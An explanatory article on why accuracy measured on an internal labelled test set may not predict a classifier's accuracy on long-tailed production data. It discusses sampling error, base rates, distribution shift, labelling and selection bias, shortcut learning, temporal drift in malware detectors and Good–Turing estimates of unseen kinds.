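# Does accuracy on an internal labelled dataset predict a classifier's performance on long-tailed production data?

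## What does a test score measure, and what is it asked to predict?

A classifier is a system that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts messages into "spam" and "not spam". Most modern classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. The organisations that build them usually test them on labelled examples held back from training, and count how often the classifier's answer matches the label. If it matches on 95 in every 100, the classifier has an accuracy of 95%.

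The held-back examples are the internal test set. After release, the classifier receives whatever inputs its users send. These are the production data, and hardly any of them are labelled. The organisation therefore knows the classifier's accuracy on the test set and has to infer its accuracy on production data. This is hardest when the production data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of the data.

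### Why a held-out score means anything

A classifier is a function from features (the words of a comment, the pixels of an image) to a class. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, point out that no classifier can always be right, because two cases with identical features may belong to different classes. The aim is to be right as often as possible on new cases, so developers split their data into a training set and a test set. A program that memorised its training examples would score perfectly on them but would have to guess at everything else. Moritz Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes a field that relies on this split. Developers may do anything they like with the training set, and their classifiers are ranked by their results on the test set.

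The statistics behind this are those of an opinion poll. Suppose some fixed process, which statisticians call a distribution, generates inputs together with their correct labels, and suppose every test example is an independent random draw from it. Each example counts 1 if the classifier gets it right and 0 if not. Test accuracy is the average of n such numbers, and it estimates accuracy on the whole distribution just as a random sample of voters estimates a vote share. The estimate has no systematic bias. Its random error shrinks with the square root of n, and for an accuracy a the 95% confidence interval is roughly

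a ± 1.96·√(a(1−a)/n).

An accuracy of 95% measured on 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.0022 and a margin of error of about ±0.4 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 94.6% and 95.4%. With 500 examples, the margin is ±1.9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calculates that in the worst case, a classifier that is right half the time, a margin of ±1 point requires 10,000 examples, or about 15,000 under a stricter bound that does not rely on a large-sample approximation.

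*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for a score to measure expected performance in this way. The test data must be independent of the classifier, the examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. The formula gives the sample size needed, but the test data become less independent of the classifier as a team reuses them. If a team scores twenty candidates on one test set, and each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, the chance that at least one misses is 64% (assuming the misses are unrelated), and the team may well release a candidate that scored high by luck. Developers also design each new version after seeing how the last one scored, a problem known as adaptive overfitting. *Dive into Deep Learning* advises consulting a test set as rarely as possible, though it acknowledges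 that the worst theoretical results may be too pessimistic.

The remaining condition is that the data come from a single distribution. A confidence interval can't show whether this holds, because it covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which examples landed in the test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. One network had scored 95.9% on the old test set, with an interval from 95.5% to 96.3%, but scored 89.7% on the new one, a larger drop than sampling error could produce. The researchers considered whether a decade of tuning against the old test set might explain the drop, but concluded that most of it came from a difference between the two distributions. The new images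 were slightly harder, even though the researchers had tried to match the original distribution.

An internal test set can meet all the statistical conditions and still represent the wrong population. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from sick patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it collected its healthy samples from students on a university campus. Testing on a random split of those samples would have given a near-perfect score with a narrow confidence interval, and that score would have validly measured how well the classifier distinguished students from elderly patients.

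The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) makes a related distinction for tests of language models in *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact items in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar items. Estimates of generalized accuracy need a wider uncertainty interval, and two models may differ significantly on the test items without differing significantly on the wider population. But an organisation about to release a classifier wants to know how it will perform on production inputs, which may not resemble the test items at all.

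### Precision, recall and the measures built on them

Accuracy is a crude summary when one class is rare. Take 1,000 comments, of which 100 are hateful, and a classifier that flags 125 of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Harmless (900) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

The classifier's accuracy is 93.5% (935 of 1,000 comments). The base rate, the share of comments that are hateful, is 10%, so a program that never flagged anything would reach 90% accuracy. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of hateful comments that the classifier flags, here 80% (80 of 100). The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, here 5% (45 of 900). Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 64% (80 of 125).

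Recall and the false positive rate each use a single row of the table, so the balance between the rows does not affect them. Precision uses both rows and falls as hateful comments become rarer. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives a 20-item example in which precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33 when the number of positives goes from ten to five, while accuracy stays at 0.6.

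All of these figures also depend on a threshold. Most classifiers give each input a score, and the organisation chooses how high a score must be for it to act. Two common measures, AUC and average precision, summarise how the classifier ranks inputs across all thresholds. AUC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

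For example, a classifier might rank six comments from most to least suspicious and put the two hateful ones first and third. There are eight ways to pair a hateful comment with a harmless one, and the hateful one ranks higher in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each hateful comment, which is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the second, giving 0.83. If ten copies of each harmless comment replace the original, the AUC is still 0.875, but average precision falls to 0.58 because ten harmless comments now rank above the second hateful one.

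A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 on any data, but its average precision is about equal to the base rate. The two metrics can differ widely for the same classifier. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, includes a simulation with a rare positive class in which AUC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32.

Saito and Rehmsmeier took such contrasts as a reason to prefer precision and recall for rare classes, and many researchers agree. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule. They prove that correcting any wrongly ordered pair of neighbours in the ranking raises AUC by the same amount, while corrections near the top raise average precision more. Which metric is preferable depends on how the organisation uses the ranking, not on rarity alone. If the test set and production have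 different base rates, their average precision values are not comparable, whereas a change in the base rate alone does not change AUC.

### How production data can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the processes that produce the test data and the production data. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write it as P(X, Y | source) ≠ P(X, Y | target), where X is the input and Y its correct label. In research papers, the shift is usually between training and test data. An organisation that randomly splits one labelled pool into training and test sets draws both from the same source, so it encounters the shift only after release.

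The standard types of distribution shift differ in which part of the distribution changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given input stays the same, for example when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs receives cartoons of them. In label shift, the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before. In winter, more of the people who cough have influenza, though influenza causes the same symptoms as in July. A given cough is then more likely to mean influenza, so label shift and covariate shift normally exclude each other. In concept shift, the right label for the same input changes, as when a fizzy drink is called "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" in another.

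Shifts in production data seldom fit neatly into one type. A moderation system that opens to a new country may meet new slang, a different share of abuse and different rules about what counts as abuse, all at once. The taxonomy in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) includes a residual category for such cases. Concept shift is the hardest type for any learning system, according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), because nothing the system learned from reflects the change. If everyone agreed overnight to call cats dogs and dogs cats, the incoming pictures would look the same, but every answer that had been correct would now be wrong. Nobody could detect this from the pictures alone, so any estimate of production accuracy made without production labels depends on an assumption about what kind of shift has occurred.

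### Two meanings of "long tail"

Researchers first used "long-tailed" to describe data with rare classes. A large collection of animal photographs contains far more dogs than pandas, so a classifier has few pandas to learn from. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022) drew attention to a tail of uncommon variations within each class in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*. Most doves in the data are white, so a classifier is less confident about a brown one, even if the data contains many doves. This imbalance also causes confusion between classes. Tractors often appear in fields, so a classifier may mistake a harvester photographed in a field for a tractor.

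Balancing the classes does not remove this long tail within each class. Tang and colleagues balanced the classes of one image collection and found that the attributes within them were as imbalanced as before. Balancing the attributes too is impractical, because colour, posture, lighting and background combine in too many ways and most datasets do not record them. *Long-Tailed Classification Based on Coarse-Grained Leading Forest and Multi-Center Loss* (2023) argues that, for this reason, industry's problems with long-tailed data go well beyond rare classes.

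For a classifier with only two classes, such as a hate-speech filter, most of the long tail consists of rare kinds of comment within each class. The share of comments that are hateful is just the base rate, which is easy to estimate from a labelled sample. Rare kinds of comment, such as a slur in a minority dialect or a victim quoting the abuse they received, are harder to see. An organisation cannot count kinds that nobody has listed, and they can go missing from a test set without anyone noticing. The test set and production data may then have the same class shares but different distributions of comments.

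### Level, ranking and subgroups

*Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* observes that researchers and practitioners expect, or at least hope, that a model that scores well on one dataset will do well on others for the same task. "Do well" can mean several things. A manager deciding how many human reviewers to hire needs to know whether a classifier that was 95% accurate internally will be about 95% accurate in production. An engineer choosing between two candidates needs to know only whether the one with the better internal score will also be better in production. Someone responsible for a particular group of users or patients needs to know how the classifier performs on that group, and an overall average may be of little use.

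These claims need different assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat every conclusion from a test score as resting on the measurement and on further assumptions, which the person drawing the conclusion has to state and defend. The accuracy level carries over to production only if the classifier makes errors at about the same rate on test and production data. The ranking of classifiers can hold even when accuracy drops sharply, provided it drops similarly for all of them. A claim about a subgroup requires enough test examples from that subgroup, and those examples must resemble its members in production.

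So the answers may differ, and in image recognition they have. Hardt summarizes the evidence as showing that model rankings replicate surprisingly well from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that lost six points on the new images ranked sixteenth among the models on the old test set and fourteenth on the new one. Hardt adds that this stability in rankings does not extend to the multi-task benchmarks now used for language models.

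A model ranking that holds across a whole test set can also reverse within a large part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several sources and tested them on X-rays from another. Across the full test set, models with higher internal accuracy did better, with a correlation of 0.86 on a scale from −1 to 1. On a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models with higher internal accuracy tended to do worse. The researchers used an algorithm to search for a subset with this property, so the result doesn't show how often a subgroup chosen in advance would behave this way. But they picked the images using one set of models and checked the pattern on others, and random subsets showed the usual positive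 correlation.

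## Why can a classifier score well internally and worse in production?

Accuracy is an average over many kinds of input, so it can fall in production for two reasons, which a short calculation can separate. Production may contain more of the kinds of input the classifier already handled poorly, or the classifier may do worse on the same kinds of input than it did in the internal test.

### A change of mix and a change within subgroups

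Divide the inputs into subgroups so that every input belongs to exactly one. For each subgroup, let p be its share of the internal test set and q its share of production data. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on that subgroup internally and b its accuracy on it in production. Internal accuracy is then Σpa, the sum of share times accuracy over all subgroups, and production accuracy is Σqb. Adding and subtracting Σqa gives

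Σqb − Σpa = Σ(q − p)a + Σq(b − a).

The term Σ(q − p)a is the change of mix, which is zero if every subgroup has the same share in both places. The term Σq(b − a) is the change within subgroups, which is zero if the classifier is as accurate on each kind of input as it was in the test. Take a classifier with these figures:

| | Internal share | Internal accuracy | Production share | Production accuracy |
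|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common inputs | 98% | 97% | 90% | 96% |
| Rare inputs | 2% | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| All inputs | 100% | 96.5% | 100% | 92.4% |

The change in mix changes overall accuracy by (0.90 − 0.98) × 0.97 + (0.10 − 0.02) × 0.70, or −2.2 percentage points. Lower accuracy within the subgroups changes it by a further 0.90 × (−0.01) + 0.10 × (−0.10), or −1.9 points. Together they account for the 4.1-point gap. Rare inputs are only a tenth of production data, but their ten-point drop lowers overall accuracy by 1.0 point, slightly more than the 0.9 points from the one-point drop on all other inputs.

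Economists have long used this kind of arithmetic, known as the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to explain differences in income between groups, as *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out. They have also long known its main weakness: the split depends on an arbitrary choice of which accuracies to weight the change of mix by. The formula above uses internal accuracies. Using production accuracies instead, with Σ(q − p)b + Σp(b − a), splits the same 4.1 points into 2.9 from the change of mix and 1.2 from changes in accuracy.

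The choice of reference group can change the conclusion as well as the numbers. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) compared the death rates of men and women in intensive care across 139 subsets of one patient dataset. With linear regression, switching the reference group reversed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets, although only two reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With a pretrained transformer, signs reversed in 76 subsets, and 19 reversals were significant. They advise analysts to report the calculation in both directions.

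The result also depends on how finely the organisation divides its inputs. If "rare inputs" covers both slang and sarcasm, and production has a higher proportion of sarcasm than the test set, some of the drop from 70% to 60% comes from a change of mix within that group. The formula can't be applied to a subgroup that is missing from the test set, because that subgroup has no internal accuracy.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for breaking down a loss of accuracy that works even when some kinds of input are missing from the training data. In its main example, a classifier trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method trains a second classifier to predict which state a person comes from, and treats people whose state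 is hard to predict as common to both. It then divides the loss of accuracy into three parts: more people of kinds familiar from West Virginia but hard to classify, a different relation between personal details and employment, and poor results on people who were rare or absent in West Virginia.

The remedy depends on the cause. If production contains more of the hard-to-classify people already represented in the internal data, reweighting that data may be enough. If the relation between features and labels has changed, the classifier may need new labels or new features. If the internal data lacks some groups, the organisation needs to collect data about them. It also needs some labelled production data to tell which of these causes applies.

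### When only the base rate changes

The two classes of a filter are themselves subgroups, and test sets often have the wrong shares of them. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and both rates carry over to production exactly. The test set is half positive, but only 0.7% of production inputs are:

| Per 10,000 inputs | Balanced test set | Production |
|---|---|---|
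| Positives | 5,000 | 70 |
| Positives flagged | 4,500 | 63 |
| Negatives flagged | 250 | about 497 |
| Precision | 95% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95% |
| Accuracy if nothing is flagged | 50% | 99.3% |

Accuracy rises in production because the classifier does better on negatives than on positives, and production has a higher proportion of negatives. Precision falls sharply because the extra negatives produce more false positives for each true positive. With a base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f, precision is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). In this example, a human reviewer checking the flagged items would find nearly eight false alarms for every real case, and a program that flagged nothing would be more accurate by over four percentage points. Accuracy can therefore hold steady or even improve while the classifier becomes almost useless for its purpose.

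*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on classifiers that detect Android malware, using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the example above, F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.20. One classifier in the paper, trained on data that were 90% malware, had an F1 of 0.98 on a test set with the same share of malware, but 0.56 when the share was 10%, which is realistic for Android apps. An earlier paper had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 for another classifier, but on a test set that was 86% malware.

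The gap caused by a different base rate is the easiest to correct. An organisation that knows its production base rate can use it to predict precision from results on a balanced test set, provided recall and the false positive rate are the same in production. They often differ because of how organisations collect and label their test sets.

### Choosing what to label

Reusing one test set many times can inflate a classifier's score, but even an unused test set may misrepresent production, often because of how its examples were chosen. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman et al., 2021) cites figures that put hateful posts at fewer than 3% of Twitter posts, so annotators would have to read more than 33,000 random posts to find 1,000 hateful ones. To save money, many teams have labelled only posts that contain words from a list of slurs and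 insults. Their test sets then contain no hateful posts without a listed word, however common such posts are in production.

To measure the effect, Rahman and colleagues built a dataset without using a word list and scored classifiers separately on posts with and without listed words. BERT, a language model widely used for classification at the time, caught 55% of the hateful posts that contained a listed word and 27% of those that did not. The second figure is rough because it represents four of only 15 posts. BERT also wrongly flagged 17% of harmless posts with a listed word and 4% of those without. A test set built from keywords would therefore have overstated both BERT's recall and its false positive rate on ordinary posts.

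Using earlier models to select items for labelling leaves a similar gap. Rahman and colleagues ran classifiers trained on five older datasets over a random sample of tweets, then asked people to label those that at least one classifier had scored as likely to be hateful. This raised the share of hateful tweets to 14%, but annotators never saw the hateful tweets that every classifier missed. The researchers acknowledge this dependence on older datasets. An organisation that labels only the items its current filter has flagged is in a worse position, because it can measure the filter's precision but learns nothing about what the filter missed.

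Teams also discard items that are hard to label. Researchers who study Android malware usually take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus programs. Pendlebury and colleagues treated an app as harmless if no program flagged it and as malware if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection they sampled from, but a classifier in production has to classify those apps too.

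In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) calculated that a threshold of four antivirus programs removes more than 56% of the apps that at least one program flags. They then rebuilt two well-known datasets with different thresholds. In one, lowering the threshold from fifteen to two reduced a classifier's average F1 from 0.84 to 0.77, and to 0.68 over the last 18 months. In the other, changing the threshold made no significant difference. Removing doubtful cases can therefore inflate a classifier's score, but the size of the effect has to be measured for each dataset.

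### Labels that are wrong or follow another policy

A test score measures agreement with the labels, which may not match the decisions the organisation wants. Three annotators judged each tweet in Rahman and colleagues' dataset, and their raw agreement on whether a tweet was hateful was only 72%. In a pilot round, annotators marked many pornographic tweets as hateful, so the researchers rewrote the instructions. If they had kept the pilot labels, a classifier that flagged pornography as hateful would have scored well on the test but violated the policy in production. An organisation runs the same risk if it changes its policy but keeps its old test set.

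Random labelling errors usually make a good classifier look worse than it is. With two classes, if a share e of the labels is wrong and these errors are independent of the classifier's mistakes, a classifier with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. For example, if true accuracy is 97% and 5% of the labels are wrong, measured accuracy is 92.3%.

Systematic labelling errors can inflate a classifier's internal score. If annotators made the same mistake throughout the data, the classifier learns it from the training half and is marked correct for repeating it on the test half. The same happens if an older version of the classifier supplied the labels. A high score may therefore show only that the classifier has copied its annotators, although a good classifier may also score low if the labels are noisy.

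### Duplicates and shortcuts

A random split assigns each item to training or testing separately, even if the items are related. Rahman and colleagues removed about 8,000 duplicates from one hate-speech dataset of about 100,000 posts. In another, two Twitter users had written 65% of the hateful posts. When posts by the same two people are in both the training and test sets, a classifier can score well by recognising their favourite phrases and topics, which is of little use on posts by anyone else. Similarly, malware developers release many variants of one program, which security researchers group into families. After a random split, the training set is likely to contain a relative of almost every malicious app in the test set.

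A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the collected data but not elsewhere. The blood-test start-up's classifier in the previous section could have learned one, since donors' ages correlated with their diagnoses. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) discusses two standard examples. Photos usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may learn to tell grass from sand, and then label a cow on a yellow background as a camel. A classifier meant to find pneumonia in chest X-rays instead learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. The token's position and the rate of pneumonia both varied between hospitals, so the position helped predict the label.

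Shortcuts arise because training only requires a function that fits the examples. Bell and Wang explain that infinitely many functions fit any given training set, and that the developer has little control over which one training finds. If background colour separates the classes as well as the animal's shape does, nothing in the training data favours shape. A random split puts the same kinds of images, such as cows on grass, in the test set, so a classifier that relies on background colour still scores well. Bell and Wang observe that researchers typically investigate such correlations only when a test set happens to expose them.

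Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, deliberately created shortcuts when training six image networks to tell men from women in photographs of faces. In one experiment, certain hair colours went with each gender in the training data. The networks averaged 99.1% accuracy on test images with the same pairing and 28.3% when the pairing changed. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the networks had largely been classifying hair. In another experiment, hair colour had no connection with gender, but the test faces had hair colours absent from training. Average accuracy fell by about 10 points, from 97.9% to 87.8%, compared with about 71 points when the shortcut stopped working.

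Something similar can happen by accident when a team gathers each class from a different source. Chow and colleagues tested this with apps from Google Play and other markets. Drebin, a widely used malware classifier, had an F1 of 0.78 when both classes came from Google Play, and 0.90 when harmless apps came from one source and malware from the other. When the researchers swapped the sources in the test set but not in the training set, the F1 fell to 0.08. No real market would look like the swapped test set, but the experiment shows that the classifier had learned to tell markets apart and that this raised its score on an ordinary held-out test.

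### Change over time

Even a test set that matches production at release goes out of date. The mix of inputs changes as new kinds appear and old ones disappear. Changes in words, software and rules also alter how well the classifier does on familiar kinds. Both changes are easy to study in malware, because public collections record dates for millions of apps.

Pendlebury and colleagues examined how much a random split hides such changes. They sampled 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016, keeping the share of malware at about 10% throughout. They tested two published classifiers. Drebin uses features such as the permissions an app requests, while MaMaDroid models which functions in the app call which others. They first used the usual method, ten-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the apps from all three years together, divides them into ten parts, and tests on each part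 after training on the other nine. They then trained the classifiers only on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016.

Drebin's F1 was 0.91 with a random split and 0.58 with a time-ordered one, and MaMaDroid's fell from 0.83 to 0.32. The base rate was the same in both tests, so it cannot account for the drops. The researchers attribute them to the random split, which lets a classifier train on samples newer than some of those it is tested on. The training set then contains early specimens of nearly every malware family, whereas in real use new families are unknown at training time.

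The comparison is weakened because the time-ordered classifiers also had much less training data. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) help to separate the effect of time order from that of training size in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, which sampled 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin's F1 was 0.85 with a random split and 0.47 with a time-ordered one. They also tested a single version of Drebin, trained on 2014 apps, on each later year. Its average F1 was 0.72 in 2015, 0.51 in 2016, and 0.39 in both 2017 and 2018. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference between 0.85 and 0.72, but it can't explain the decline after 2015, since the classifier did not change.

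The decay has continued in newer apps. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with no data for 2015. They trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as an ordinary test set. The best classifier had an F1 of 97.5% on that test set, 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2% on apps from 2018 to 2025.

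F1 depends on the base rate, and this dataset contains few malicious apps for some of the later years, so the fall in F1 alone does not prove that the classifier got worse. The error rates within each class are better evidence. The classifier missed about 2% of malware in the held-back months, 51% in 2016–2017 and 64% after that, while its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. An organisation that monitored only complaints about false alarms would have missed the decline in detection.

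Performance decays at different rates in different settings. In the study by Haque and colleagues, F1 partly recovered between 2019 and 2022 before dropping again in 2024, and on another collection of Android apps the same type of classifier fell only from 86% to 68%. Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on one year and tested it on the next, and its average F1 ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 depending on the pair of years. Kan and colleagues found weaker drift in malicious Windows programs and PDF files. Similarly, *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that a standard classifier from EMBER, a project on Windows malware, fell only from 0.948 to 0.905 between mid-2023 and late 2024. Outside malware, three systems compared in *SEROA* (2026) that identify online services from encrypted internet traffic all scored above 90% with a random split and about 75% with a time-based one.

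AI systems that do not learn from a dated set of labelled malware may lose accuracy more slowly over time. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that run an app and judge its behaviour without such training. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of a conventional classifier trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5% to 61.5%. The agents still missed about 23% of malware in 2021, partly because some apps show malicious behaviour only under conditions the agents did not trigger.

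A classifier's apparent decline over time can also come largely from a change in the base rate. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on dated Reddit posts and found that most scored lower at detecting hateful posts from 2022 than from 2017. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. But the share of hateful posts also fell, from about 50% of the sample to 29%, judging by the scores of one small model that appears to have labelled every post harmless. Given those shares, GPT-4o's published scores imply a recall of about 81% in both years and a false positive rate that rose from roughly 31% to 36%. Most of the drop in its F1 therefore came from the smaller share of hateful posts. Only the small rise in false positives suggests that the model handled newer language less well.

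### When the internal score is too low

Several of these causes can also make a classifier score worse internally than in production, most clearly when a team deliberately fills the test set with hard examples. The classifier in the first example, with internal accuracies of 97% on common inputs and 70% on rare ones, would score 83.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each. In production, with 2% rare inputs and the same accuracies, it would score 96.5%. Some hate-speech datasets even contain posts that people wrote specifically to fool a classifier, a method that Di Bonaventura and colleagues warn can produce unrealistic distributions. Such test sets are useful for finding weaknesses, but average accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy in production.

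A time-ordered test can also be too harsh. In their main comparison, Pendlebury and colleagues left their classifiers unchanged for two years, whereas an organisation that retrains every month faces only a month of change at a time. Industrial partners told Chow and colleagues that they still see malware circulating years after it first appeared. A test that dates each app by its creation leaves out this old malware, so it may contain a larger share of new families than users meet. Removing duplicates can also make a test too harsh if production contains many copies of the same item, as is common with spam. The copies should stay out of the training half, but the test half should contain them in the proportion in which they arrive.

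Shortcuts and related samples shared between training and test data nearly always inflate a score, because a random split leaves whatever the classifier exploited in training present in the test data. The effect of other flaws is harder to predict. Both *TESSERACT* studies included a deliberately faulty test in which the harmless apps and the malware came from different periods. In Pendlebury and colleagues' data, this raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 in a realistic test to 0.77, apparently because the classifier could distinguish the periods. In Kan and colleagues' larger dataset, the same kind of fault lowered F1 from 0.47 to 0.30.

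## What do rare cases do to the score and to real performance?

If an organisation draws its test examples at random from production data and labels them correctly, its measured accuracy is an unbiased estimate of production accuracy, however many rare kinds of input the data contain. A long tail does not by itself widen the confidence interval, which depends only on the accuracy and the number of examples.

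Suppose 5% of the comments on a site belong to 5,000 rare kinds, each of which makes up one comment in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 comments will contain about 500 rare comments, covering about 480 of the 5,000 kinds. Roughly 90% of the rare kinds are missing, but this does not distort the overall score, because the rare comments in the sample are a random selection of all rare comments. If the classifier gets 70% of rare comments right in production, it will get about 350 of those 500 right in the test.

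Test accuracy becomes an unreliable guide to production performance when the test set systematically leaves out rare kinds of input, for example because a team wrote it from a list of known kinds or dropped every kind with too few examples. Even with a random test set, overall accuracy can be high while the classifier fails almost every time on one kind of input.

### Kinds that nobody has collected

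If one in 20,000 production inputs is of a particular kind, a random test set of 10,000 has about a 61% chance of containing no examples of it, since (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.61. The test set has about a 30% chance of containing exactly one example, in which case measured accuracy on that kind is either 0% or 100%. A service that handles a million inputs a day would receive about 50 of this kind daily.

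One rare kind of case hardly affects overall accuracy, but thousands of them together might. The missing mass is the share of a population that belongs to kinds absent from a sample. The Good–Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample by the sample size.

This works because each example can be treated as the next input after all the others, and its kind is new only if no other example shares it. The share of examples that are the only one of their kind therefore estimates how often the next input will be of a new kind. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain that the estimate is exactly unbiased for a sample with one example fewer, so its bias for the full sample is at most 2/(n + 1).

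If 400 kinds appear exactly once among 10,000 production inputs, the estimated missing mass is 400/10,000, or 4%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error is at most 0.618/n, so the typical random error for 10,000 inputs is at most about 0.8 percentage points.

Suppose the team builds its test set only from the kinds of cases it has collected, and the kinds it hasn't collected make up 4% of production traffic. If the classifier scores 98% on the test set but would score 70% on the uncollected kinds, its production accuracy is 0.96 × 98% + 0.04 × 70%, or 96.9%. The drop of 1.1 points is easy to overlook, but it raises the error rate by more than half, from 2% to 3.1%. The uncollected kinds account for 38% of the errors.

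The Good–Turing estimate supplies the 4% in this calculation but not the 70%. To estimate the 70%, the team can take some of the 400 kinds that appeared once, leave them out of training, and test the classifier on them. This gives a rough measure of accuracy on unfamiliar kinds. Discarding the kinds that appeared once as too rare to test would lose the best available evidence about the rest of the tail.

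The estimate describes the population that the team sampled, so a sample of posts containing listed slurs gives the missing mass only for such posts. Its relative error can also be large when the missing mass is tiny. For example, the estimate is zero if no kind appears exactly once in the sample, though unseen kinds may well exist. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no method can keep the relative error small for every possible distribution, however large the sample.

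The result also depends on what counts as a kind. The missing mass is close to 100% if every distinct comment is its own kind, since nearly all of them appear once, and zero if the only kinds are "hateful" and "harmless". In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) also count kinds that have some examples but too few. They found that about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples, both in recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and in 275 hospital admissions. They take this agreement as evidence of a general property of machine learning systems.

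That conclusion is too strong. Sorting 275 admissions by detailed diagnosis code was bound to leave most codes with only a few admissions. In a public dataset of sensor recordings, Pal and colleagues raised the number of kinds from 14 to 78 by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, and the share of thinly covered data also rose. They calculated these shares from the observed frequencies, which give no weight to unseen kinds. A more useful definition would make each kind narrow enough that the classifier performs about equally well throughout it.

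### What a classifier can learn from one example

A rare kind of case may appear only once in the training data. Neural networks tend to fit such examples almost perfectly, along with oddities and labelling mistakes. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a classifier must memorise single examples to come close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data, although textbooks usually treat such close fitting as a fault.

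In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds photographed in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. The classifier cannot do well on a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example from it. Suppose only one of the n training examples comes from a particular subpopulation. Memorising its label will help with similar inputs later if that subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the population, but is useless if the example is an outlier that will almost never recur. The classifier cannot tell which is true from a single example, so if it ignores outliers, it will also miss useful cases.

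Feldman proves that a classifier's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of training examples that are the only one of their kind and that the classifier fails to fit. Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that appears exactly once in the training data. Feldman illustrates this with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common). About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that does not fit these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

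Even the best possible classifier has an error rate of about 15% in this example. The Good–Turing estimate implies that if 17% of the training examples are each the only one of their kind, about 17% of new inputs will be of kinds the classifier has never seen. The classifier has to guess among ten classes for these inputs and is wrong nine times out of ten, which gives an overall error rate of 0.17 × 0.9, or about 15%.

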